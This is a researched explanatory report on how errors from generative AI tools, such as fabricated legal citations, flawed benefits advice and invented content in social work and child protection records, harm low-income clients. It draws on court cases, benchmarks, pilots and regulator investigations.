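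One of the firm's attorneys found the two nonexistent cases while preparing for the hearing. The firm told the court they were typing errors and offered real cases with similar names, which did not support the argument either. At the hearing, the attorney said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that someone might have. He and the managing attorney later accepted that someone probably had.

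The court granted the asylum seekers' petition anyway, in November 2025. Their case depended mainly on their documentary evidence and on whether the immigration judge had good reason to disbelieve them. Judges can assess both from the record and from law they already know, so a false citation on a side issue may make no difference. In the first section's simple model of harm, an error like this gets past the lawyer but does not change the outcome.

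The firm's other clients may have fared worse. The court found more nonexistent cases in briefs the firm had filed for two other people. It also suspended both attorneys from practising before it for six months, so their clients there presumably had to find another lawyer or wait.

### Where the money went

| Case | Lawyer | AI use | Financial penalty | Client afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
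| *Farris* | Court-appointed | Admitted | No pay for the appeal | New appointed lawyer, briefing restarted |
| *Ayinde* | Legal aid | Denied, never settled | £2,000 each from barrister and law centre, to the council | Already housed |
| *Alvarez* | Funding not stated | Admitted | $1,500 to the court | New appointed lawyer, briefing restarted |
| *Coleman* | Private firm, funding unclear | Admitted | $2,000 to the prosecutor's office | 90 days to apply again |
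| *Hayes* | Federal defender | Not admitted | $1,500 fine | Not reported |
| *Sandoval* | Private practice, funding unclear | Admitted | $5,000 fine | Public defender took over, appeal pending |
| *LNU* | Private firm | Denied, then conceded as probable | $2,500 from each attorney, to the court | Petition granted |

None of these penalties went to a client, because sanctions exist to deter lawyers and to repay courts and opponents for wasted time. A client who wants compensation, or wants a court to undo a decision, has to use other procedures, which have their own obstacles.

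The size of the penalty also has little to do with the client's loss. Farris lost months, but his lawyer paid no fine. The lawyers in *LNU* were suspended even though they won their case. The courts mostly responded to how honest the lawyers were. The Ninth Circuit said it might have been more lenient if the two attorneys had disclosed the AI use and apologised, and the Sixth Circuit gave Howe credit for his candour. This seems a sensible way to get lawyers to own up quickly, which also helps clients, but it makes the sanctions a poor guide to how much harm AI errors do.

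The useful remedy for Farris, Alvarez and Coleman was a fresh start, which may well be worth more than a few thousand dollars to someone in prison. All three got it because a judge or an opponent noticed the error, which would have been unlikely if the error had been an omission.

### False citations from the other side

An AI error can also come from the opposing side, and the client's own lawyer then needs to catch it. *Prosecutor Used Flawed A.I. to Keep a Man in Jail* (2025) describes such a case involving Kyle Kjoller, a 57-year-old welder represented by a public defender. A court in Nevada County, California, ordered him held without bail in April 2025 on charges of illegal gun possession. That August, lawyers from the nonprofit Civil Rights Corps filed a petition challenging his detention.

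The prosecutors' response cited eight cases. Three did not exist and three others contained nothing like what the prosecutors claimed, according to *California Courts Send Clear Message*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. The prosecutor responsible told the defence that she had done her research too fast, and then described the problems in a brief as "scrivener's errors" (clerical slips).

The Court of Appeal twice refused to consider sanctions, without giving reasons. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court sent the matter back and told the Court of Appeal to make the district attorney explain himself, the appellate firm Horvitz & Levy reported. The district attorney's office then conceded that the filing had "all the markings" of AI errors. It acknowledged serious citation errors in four cases and said it had not been fully prepared for the technology's risks.

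In the latest ruling, in August 2026, the Court of Appeal decided to appoint a referee. The referee's job is to take evidence and make findings of fact on sanctions, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*. So more than a year after the first false filings, no court had decided whether to punish anyone.

*AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports the account of Madison Maxwell, who handled three of the four cases in her first job after law school. In a sworn declaration, she said that a supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training, that the departure of senior staff had increased her workload, and that the supervisor had refused to let her report the errors immediately. Maxwell was arguing against sanctions on herself, so she had reason to blame the office.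 If she is right, though, prosecutors can be low-resource intermediaries too, and their errors harm defendants.

Kjoller was convicted of several firearms charges, but that does not settle whether he should have been jailed while awaiting trial. If the false citations helped keep him there, no later ruling can undo the months he spent in jail. The state Supreme Court asked for consideration of whether the errors affected any of the cases.

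Kjoller had help from a specialist nonprofit. A Californian defender with less than an hour per case can hardly check her own citations, let alone the prosecution's. The California Public Defenders Association argued that courts should especially deter errors by prosecutors, because those are less likely to be discovered. The association represents defence lawyers, but the workload figures make its argument plausible.

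### What the case counts leave out

The French researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known database of court cases involving AI-generated falsehoods. The Sacramento Bee reported in April 2026 that the database contained more than 800 American cases from the previous three years. By August, according to CalMatters, it had more than 130 from California. It includes cases involving people who represent themselves as well as lawyers.

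These counts include only filings in which somebody noticed a problem. They can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. A rising count could mean that the tools make more errors, that more people use them, or that judges and opponents have started to check. The database can also include a case without any information about whether the client was worse off.

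For legal aid, the larger gap is in work that never reaches a judge, such as the advice and brief services that most clients get. An adviser who relies on an AI tool might tell a tenant that she has missed the deadline to respond to an eviction claim when she still has three days. If the tenant then does nothing and loses by default, the court record will show only that she did not respond, and no one will add her case to a database of AI errors.

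Even in court, counts of AI errors capture fabrications more readily than inaccuracies. The Ninth Circuit observed that inaccuracies may be more dangerous in the long run because they are more likely to go unnoticed. In *Farris*, a strange file name helped raise the judges' suspicions. A lawyer would be more likely to escape notice if they renamed the file and their tool misread real cases without inventing quotations.

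The documented cases also can't establish that scarcity causes these errors. Legal technology experts at UCLA told CalMatters that they suspect overworked lawyers, judges and court staff are the most likely to use AI and the least able to check it. Siddell's sense of being rushed and Maxwell's account fit that suspicion. But well-funded lawyers make the same mistakes. The High Court of Justice considered *Ayinde* together with a claim for £89.4 million in which 18 of 45 citations were to nonexistent cases. It also described an American case in which lawyers from K&L Gates, a large international firm, filed invented citations. Scarcity probably makes checking less likely, but it is clearly not the only reason lawyers fail to check.

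### How often legal research tools are wrong

Because court cases don't provide an error rate, tests of the tools themselves are more useful here. The best known is *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues (2025), who put questions to commercial legal research tools in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the source it cited did not support it. As the Ninth Circuit noted in *LNU*, the rates for tools from the two main legal databases, Lexis and Westlaw, were 17% and 33%. (The order gives Westlaw the lower figure and Lexis the higher one. In the study it was the other way round.)

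Typical errors included misunderstanding what a court had decided, presenting an argument the court had rejected as if it were the ruling, and ignoring which courts outrank others. Howe's brief contains an error of the first kind, describing the court in *Washington* as reversing an increase that it had upheld.

A brief usually depends on several answers, so the risk accumulates. If each answer has a probability *e* of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* answers is

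1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If 17% of answers contain an error and nobody checks them, 84% of briefs that rely on ten answers would contain at least one error. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and current error rates are probably much lower. But even at 2% per answer, 18% of these briefs would contain an error. Errors may cluster in difficult areas of law, in which case fewer briefs would be affected, but those briefs would contain more errors on average.

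*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence. The study randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a tool that searches legal sources, with a general reasoning model from OpenAI, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and made them considerably faster on most tasks. Students with the general model produced some additional hallucinations, while those with the legal tool produced about as many as students without AI, who also made such mistakes. So a well-designed tool need not add errors. But the students were doing exercises, and the trial did not test how carefully lawyers with hundreds of open cases would check the same output.

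### The argument for using the tools anyway

Legal aid organisations have a serious reason to accept some risk. LSC estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. This figure includes people who never looked for a lawyer, so it is much higher than the 49% of eligible applicants whom LSC-funded organisations turn away.

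In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2024) tested whether AI could help legal aid professionals by giving about 200 of them access to AI tools for up to two months. Around nine in ten said the tools made them more productive, and about three-quarters intended to keep using them. Some participants, chosen at random, also received extra support, such as office hours and examples of how colleagues used the tools, and this group reported better results.

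This is promising, but it doesn't show that clients were better off. The trial randomly assigned extra support, not access to AI, so it had no comparable group working without the tools. Participants also estimated their own productivity gains. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers were very poor at judging their chatbot's accuracy, and legal aid staff could easily feel faster while missing errors.

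Rough arithmetic shows why the access argument is still hard to dismiss. If the 1.8 million people turned away are 49% of eligible applicants, LSC-funded organisations help roughly 1.9 million a year. Suppose AI freed 10% of their capacity, after allowing for checking time, but errors that staff missed gave 1% of everyone they helped a worse result than before. The organisations could help almost 190,000 more people, and about 20,000 people would get a worse result. The 10% and 1% are invented, and one lost home may outweigh several pieces of useful advice. But the errors would have to be much more common or more serious than this before turning people away became the better policy.

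The gains depend on what organisations do with the time saved. If an office uses it to see more clients and its staff stay as rushed as before, more people get help, but the staff can still miss errors for the same reasons. If it uses the time to check drafts, it may help few additional people. The seven LSC-funded organisations about to test Microsoft's Copilot could find out which happens if they record errors and client outcomes as well as hours saved.

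The argument is much weaker in criminal cases. American courts must provide a lawyer to a defendant who faces prison and cannot afford one, including for a first appeal, so defendants would rarely go without a lawyer if lawyers did not use AI. AI might still give an overloaded defender more time for each client. But Farris was entitled to a lawyer with or without CoCounsel, so the tool could have helped him only by making Howe's brief better than the one Howe would have written without it.

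## What has happened to people who depend on public benefits?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case in which a worker's generative AI tool caused someone to lose benefits. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. An AI error in a legal brief can become public because courts publish their decisions, but benefits agencies decide cases in private, and advice to claimants often leaves no record. The fullest record of how automated errors affect claimants, and of who eventually bears the harm, comes from older systems that did not use generative AI.

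### The tools now in use

American states mostly use AI to look for mistakes in SNAP cases before paying benefits. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested systems. By March 2026, Michigan's system had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, according to David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health department. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) adds that he reported more than $150,000 in potential errors from about 1,500 reviews, or roughly $100 per review.

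States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for building generative AI and other machine learning systems. The department said it does not process cases with "public-facing generative AI", which does not rule out a private generative model.

Nevada spent about $1 million on software from SAS that gives each suspected error a risk score, Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. West Virginia bought the same software for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors. In New York City, an official said AI looks for mismatched calculations before a worker processes a case, according to ArcaMax. At least some of these systems probably do not use generative AI.

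Code for America, a civic technology nonprofit, is working with the AI company Anthropic on a SNAP Policy Navigator that answers eligibility workers' questions. According to StateScoop, they also plan to use Anthropic's Claude models to review eligibility documents. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes a generative assistant that caseworkers are testing to fill in benefits applications. If that assistant enters the wrong income and the caseworker misses it, the client may be the one who signs the incorrect form.

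### Incentives in the 2025 budget law

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the federal budget law of July 2025, gives states a strong reason to buy these tools. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, a state's share will depend on its payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a percentage of benefit spending. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), a state will pay 5% of benefits if its error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more. States with rates above 13.32% get a temporary delay. Based on the 2025 figures, 35 states may have to pay.

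Small changes in the error rate can therefore be worth a lot of money. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, estimate that Michigan, with a rate of 9.89%, would owe about $300 million a year, and 50% more if its rate reached 10%. Nevada's rate is 6.22%, and getting it below 6% would save the state about $50 million a year, so a $1 million tool could be a sensible gamble even if it probably won't work. Bergh and Rosenbaum want Congress to repeal the cost-sharing, but these estimates follow fairly directly from the law and the published error rates. The first year's bill depends on the error rate for fiscal year 2025 or 2026, which have both ended, so tools that states buy now can only reduce later bills.

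The payment error rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly refuses or cuts off.

| Mistake | In the payment error rate? | Effect on the household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overpayment | Yes | Usually has to repay |
| Underpayment | Yes | Gets too little food money |
| Wrongful denial or cut-off | No | Gets nothing |

A separate federal measure covers wrongful denials, but it carries no comparable penalty. Bergh and Rosenbaum argue that some states have already tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder to get. States can also do this unintentionally. Overpayments made up about 87% of the dollars counted in the 2025 error rate, so a tool that looks for payment errors will mostly find reasons to pay less.

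The law also changed the rules that workers have to apply. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025) lists groups no longer exempt from the work requirement, including homeless people, veterans and young adults who aged out of foster care. A caseworker who passed on an outdated chatbot answer could cause a homeless veteran to lose his benefits.

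### How well models answer benefits questions

The newest test is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). It contains 459 questions about SNAP, covering every state, and the published scores use 230 of them. One AI model plays a client who asks the tested model a question and answers its follow-ups, and another grades the tested model's replies against a list of criteria that SNAP experts approved. On 12 October 2026 the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93% of those criteria.

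This does not mean that 23% of its answers were wrong, because an answer can lose marks for being incomplete. One question asks how long leftover benefits stay on a card after someone in Missouri stops being eligible. A complete answer gives the 274-day limit and warns against building up a large balance that someone could steal. An answer without the warning loses marks but may do no harm, whereas omitting the time limit could cost the client money. The AI grader was also somewhat strict. On a sample of points that human experts also graded, it failed 15 that they had passed and passed only seven that they had failed, so the true scores are probably a few percentage points higher.

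Follow-up questions made the most difference. The average score was 28.2% when a model had to reply to a single question without searching the web. Web search alone raised it to 32.7%, conversation alone to 52.7%, and both together to 58.4%. This could be a problem for hurried workers. Doctors in the *NOHARM* study exchanged fewer than two messages per case with their AI. A caseworker who does the same will get much weaker answers than those behind the headline scores, unless she includes all the relevant facts at the start. Speed is also an obstacle. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 30 minutes per question, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took less than four minutes but scored only 65%.

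Models did poorly on local office procedures, recent changes to immigrants' eligibility and questions that combined several rules. They did worst on overpayments and fraud, at 41.5%, although that category had only six questions.

Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models are not yet reliable enough to advise people on SNAP. That seems right for a client using a chatbot alone. For a caseworker, it is more useful to compare the tool's answers with what she would have said without it, but the benchmark has no human score. A tool with access to an agency's internal manuals might also do better.

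### The Los Angeles pilot

Some caseworkers have used a chatbot with real clients. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of them used the chatbot, submitting an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at sites where staff took an active part in training and where their organisation and colleagues encouraged them.

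Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, but this estimate comes from a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers, not from the pilot. The trial is almost certainly the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, since the size, the partner organisation and most of the authors match. The gain in that experiment was roughly 40% of the unaided caseworkers' score. The two reports therefore provide one piece of evidence about accuracy, and it concerns test questions. The pilot's results on whether the chatbot made the job less demanding were inconclusive.

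Nava PBC, which built the chatbot, gives some reasons for the low use in *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025). Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the tool existed. Others thought they already knew the answer, or wanted details of local shelters, which the chatbot did not have. Some worried about outdated rules and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated. That worry looks reasonable, because Congress changed SNAP's work rules in the summer of 2025.

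The evaluation's listed outcomes do not include whether clients received the benefits they were entitled to. About 40 people submitted 14 prompts each, or roughly 560 in total. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time (an invented figure), it would have given about 56 wrong answers. Some would have been harmless and caseworkers would have caught others, but the pilot can't show how many affected a client.

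### A trial with government staff

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a generative AI tool with eight Colorado employees who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, these employees send follow-up questions to one or both. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions. The employees worked on 200 old claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Senior colleagues then compared the drafts without knowing which had been written with the tool.

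The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the drafts written with it. All eight employees still rated it useful. They sent only 22% of its drafts unedited, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones.

The employees checked AI drafts better than the doctors in the patient-message simulation did, but under much easier conditions, with ten claims a week and no backlog. Without AI, the same employees wrote better questions during the trial than the agency had originally sent on these claims, so they were probably either more skilled than typical staff or more careful than usual. The unedited AI drafts also tended to be better than the original questions, though there were only 90 comparisons. The tool might therefore help an agency that is short of time or experienced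 staff, but people are also least likely to edit its drafts under those conditions. The model was small because it had to run inside the agency's own secure system, and a current model might save more time.

### Why a wrongful denial would be hard to trace

Blake reports that Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a correct case as a mistake. In the summer of 2026, the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, asked the state for documents about false or unreliable AI output. Nevada says its system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays, but the state would have to recheck the flagged cases to know that.

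When most cases are correct, even a fairly accurate tool can produce many false flags. In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000 cases contain a mistake. The tool flags 80 of those, but it also flags 10% of the 900 correct cases, which is another 90. More than half of its 170 flags are wrong.

A false flag can lead indirectly to a household losing its benefits. An eligibility worker might respond to the flag by writing to ask for another payslip. If the household misses the letter or can't get the payslip in time, the agency may close the case. The official reason would be missing paperwork, and the household would have no way of knowing that a false flag had prompted the request.

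Michigan's department says, "The eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision." Human review is a safeguard if workers have time to disagree with the tool. But it also means that the file will show the decision as the worker's and that the worker may get the blame, which is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

AI errors would also be hard to distinguish from the many mistakes that agencies already make. Magesh and colleagues cite federal data in which 44% of SNAP denials were incorrect. The federal measure also counts procedural mistakes, such as a faulty notice, so the share of denials that went to eligible people is probably lower. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *'I just wanted to give up'*, describe Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was denied Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in 2025.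 She was eligible, but the state's benefits system had made an error. Noon is a former bank manager who is good with technology, yet she needed months to get the decision reversed. The reporters do not attribute the error to generative AI, but a claimant in her position would be unlikely to know whether AI had caused it.

National enrolment totals don't help much in detecting wrongful cut-offs caused by AI, because a few thousand would barely show in declines as large as the recent ones. *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (Mulvihill and Schuettler, 2026) reports that SNAP enrolment fell by more than 13% in a year. In Arizona, ProPublica found that nearly 47% of participants had lost benefits as an underfunded agency applied the new law.

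### When the mistake gives a household too much

A household can also suffer from an error in its favour, because it usually has to repay overpaid SNAP benefits even when the agency made the mistake. No Kid Hungry (2026), an anti-hunger campaign, notes that agencies must try to recover overpayments whatever the cause. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that state agencies were at fault for more than half of the money overpaid in fiscal year 2023.

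Suppose an AI tool misreads a payslip, the eligibility worker accepts its figure, and a family gets $60 a month too much for a year. The family spends the money on food and then owes $720. When the agency made the error, federal rules generally limit deductions from continuing benefits to 10% of the monthly amount or $10, whichever is greater. A family that gets $300 a month would lose $30 a month for two years, while the worker and the vendor may lose nothing.

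This is a good argument for tools that check cases before payment. If Nevada's system correctly stops an overpayment, it saves the household from a debt and improves the state's error rate. SAS says that Nevada's workers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. Some of the households involved may be better off than if the state had found the mistake a year later. Whether the tool is good for claimants overall depends on how many correct payments it leads workers to delay or reduce, which cannot be determined from the published figures.

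### Older systems in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) from 2013, and Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme known as Robodebt from the mid-2010s. Both followed fixed rules and did not use generative AI. Both could wrongly treat income as if people had earned it evenly over time.

Suppose a woman earns $3,000 a month from January to June, loses her job and claims benefits from July to December. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Her income for the year is $18,000, which averages $1,500 a month. A system that relies on the average will calculate that she failed to report $1,500 of earnings in every month she claimed.

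MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of misrepresentation in its first two years, States Newsroom reports. It treated even minor discrepancies as possible fraud and gave people ten days to respond. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a 400% penalty, so someone who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud.

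The agency's staff had little chance to catch these errors. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefits claimants, told States Newsroom that people could get a human to look at their case only by appealing to an administrative judge. Even then, nobody could explain how the system had reached its finding. Arkansas had a similar problem with an algorithm that set home-care hours for Medicaid patients. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half no one on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

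More than 1,000 people accused through MiDAS declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each before any legal fees. By then they had waited roughly nine to eleven years. Others got repayments or damages through separate lawsuits and settlements. The state paid the compensation, and lawyers also pursued the companies that had helped build the system.

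Robodebt was much larger. Australian officials used to investigate mismatches between tax and welfare records themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes over jobs they had left years earlier. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the debts were wrong, but the scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on income averaging was invalid.

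In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and agreed in 2020 to pay another A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Evidence from the inquiry helped the claimants' lawyers reopen the case, and in September 2025, when some people had waited nine years, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Spread evenly over the 433,000 people, the two compensation payments come to about A$1,350 per person, on top of the refunds.

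Taxpayers eventually funded most of the compensation in both countries, but claimants bore the losses first. Claimants could sue as groups partly because each system had made the same mistake thousands of times. People harmed by a generative tool may find this harder. The tool might misread one family's payslip and misstate a rule to another, with a different worker approving each decision. The families might then never discover that they had the same complaint.

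## What happens when AI errors enter social work records?

When a social worker files a false note about a mother, she usually sees no sign of it, whereas a family that loses its benefits at least knows something has happened. The note stays in her child's file, where later social workers read it before they meet her. Parts of it may go to the police, a school, a doctor or a court.

Suppose an AI tool writes that a mother talked about suicide when she did not, and the social worker misses the error. A colleague who takes over the case copies the sentence into an assessment, and a third worker repeats it in a statement for court. To the judge, it looks as if three professionals noticed the same thing, but all of them relied on one invented sentence. Correcting the original note would not change the copies, and the mother can't use any right to correct her data until she knows what the file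 contains.

A longer file is also more likely to contain an error. If 0.5% of notes (an invented figure) still contained a serious error after checking, a child's file of 100 notes would have a 39% chance of containing at least one serious error, by the formula used earlier for legal briefs.

Some people eventually read the files written about them. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, called the file "a record of their life" in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. He was arguing for AI, because he thinks it will give adults who come back for their files a fuller account of their early years.

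### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Morgan's council uses an AI transcription tool, which records a conversation and uses a language model to turn it into a case note or another official document. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, a study of these tools, in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025. The interviews covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the others were council managers and outside experts.

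The social workers mostly liked the tools. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the project, told the CELCIS webinar that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Many also felt they listened better when they didn't have to take notes.

But even enthusiasts had seen errors. One social worker's tool generated a reference to suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. She removed it before it reached the council's system. Other errors did get through. A social worker quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* had seen wrong names on a child's file and an irrelevant passage about someone's cat. Another interviewee called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time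 rewriting it.

Some interviewees read through a draft note for two minutes and pasted it into the system, while others checked line by line and saved no time. Parker (2026), an associate director at the Institute, reports in an article also called *Scribe and prejudice?* that some spent hours checking.

None of the social workers thought errors were getting through in their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' work. They may have been right about their own records, but most of the doctors who let errors through in the patient-message simulation also trusted their drafts.

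Interviews can show that these errors happen, but they can't give an error rate. Most councils don't have one either because, as Bruff explained, their evaluations tend to measure time saved. The study also didn't compare AI notes with ordinary ones. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as a stretched social worker's own. That seems plausible, since someone who writes up three visits late at night will forget things that a recording could supply. Compared with the AI's errors, though, the social worker's are probably more often omissions and less often vivid events that never took place.

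The errors may also affect some people more than others. Bruff cited academic evidence that transcription tools can be less accurate for people who have certain accents or speech impediments, or whose first language isn't English. Some of those people would also find it harder to challenge a false record.

Councils differ over how to use the time the tool saves. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one, which would double the number of notes to check. Morgan ruled out using the tool to increase caseloads, and he requires staff to edit every note. He said his council's pilot saved them up to nine hours a week on average.

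### When a parent disputes the note

In an April 2026 family justice lecture, a speaker said that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). An English court can put a child in care only if it finds that the child is suffering significant harm or is likely to, and an invented sentence about a parent's suicidal thoughts could form part of the evidence for that finding.

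If a parent denies saying something that the AI-generated notes attribute to her, the recording would settle the question. But Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Care cases usually last for months, so the recording may be gone before a judge hears the dispute. Lefley also worries that parents could falsely dispute accurate notes because they know no recording exists.

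Social workers' handwritten notes never came with a recording either, so courts have always had to decide disputes over what was said without one. AI changes the quality of the other evidence. A social worker who wrote her own note had to recall the conversation, and a lawyer could question her about what she remembered. If she skimmed an AI draft for two minutes, she may remember little beyond the draft. The draft may also seem more trustworthy than a handwritten note because it came from a recording, even where the language model guessed to fill a gap in poor audio.

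Keeping every recording would also create a problem, because councils would hold thousands of hours of families' most private conversations. In criminal cases, police and prosecutors in England and Wales have stressed the importance of keeping the audio when they use AI to transcribe it. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree on a standard for the family courts. Lefley's suicide example is hypothetical, but the Institute's interviewee found a similar sentence in her own draft.

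People who use social care also seem to want AI notes checked. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) surveyed carers in England. They randomly assigned each carer to read about a care assessment that used handwritten notes, AI notes checked by a social worker, or AI notes with no mention of a check. Jed Meers told the CELCIS webinar that attitudes were much worse on nearly every measure when no check was mentioned. When the AI notes were checked, carers rated them higher than handwritten notes on transparency, but lower on privacy and on whether the person was treated as more than a case. The promise of a check clearly reassures people, and would presumably reassure them just as much if the check took two minutes.

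### A doll in a child protection report

The best-documented case of an AI error in a social work record comes from Victoria, Australia. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), described it in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

The case concerned a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. Within days of hearing about the charges, child protection staff applied to the Children's Court, which made interim orders removing the child from the parents. Around September 2023, a worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the court, which had yet to decide on long-term arrangements.

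The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the doll among the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also reduced violent sexual behaviour to "alleged misconduct". ChatGPT had taken a real detail that was evidence of danger and presented it as evidence of good parenting. Anyone who read the whole report closely could have seen the contradiction, but the worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off.

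About a week later, before another hearing, a lawyer for the department read the report. The lawyer found the language unusual and the risk assessment inadequate, and suspected that the report's author had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report, gave the court a new one, and told the family and the regulator.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but claimed to have checked and modified the output and denied entering personal information. OVIC did not accept the denial, partly because someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed every name and then put them all back.

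The flawed report did not change any decision by the department or the court. The child was already living away from the parents, which probably gave the lawyer time to catch the error before it did any damage. If a court had been about to decide whether to send a child home, a week might have been too long. But the mother, the father and the child's carer did suffer some harm. They variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

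### How many other records

The department then reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them, including in court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The worker had shown colleagues how to use the tool, and the team had known about it for at least three or four months, though no one else admitted using it.

The 100 cases are an unreliable count of possible AI use, not a count of errors. The reviewers looked for signs such as American spelling, overly positive descriptions and sentences that made no sense, and they sometimes disagreed about a document. The unit already had problems with the thoroughness of its work, so a person could easily have written a bad paragraph without AI. The department concluded that none of the other cases could have affected the assessment of risk as badly as the one involving the doll.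 OVIC agreed after looking at only nine examples.

One of the nine described a family home in great detail, including empty pizza boxes and "mildew creeping up the walls". A worker may have seen all of this. But the worker in the doll case had used ChatGPT to turn bullet points into full paragraphs, and if someone did the same here, later readers could not tell which details came from the visit. A parent trying to show that her home had improved could have to argue about mildew that never existed.

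Nearly 900 employees across the department, almost 13% of its workforce, opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

The lawyer caught the error largely because the report read strangely, much as an odd file name helped expose the false quotations in *Farris*. Such clues will probably become rarer as models write better, and some employers may also remove them. In Dumfries and Galloway, Morgan asks managers to make sure that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI produced them. Making records more personal should improve them, but removing signs of AI use could make errors harder to find unless managers also check that the content is true.

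### The order to block the tools

In September 2024 OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles, because it had not taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate or secure. The department had pointed to its general technology policy, its online training and some briefings for managers. OVIC thought that frontline staff could not have worked out from these how to use ChatGPT safely, or whether they could use it at all. The department issued specific guidance in October 2023, but the worker had already drafted the report by then.

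The regulator ordered the department to do the following:

- tell child protection staff not to use outside AI text tools for their work
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and look regularly for new ones to block
- stop the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot
- confirm that it had taken these steps, and report four times on how well they were working.

None of this gave the family anything. The department accepted the orders but called the case an isolated incident. It also said the investigation had not found that staff used AI to write content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that the investigation had found staff doing this.

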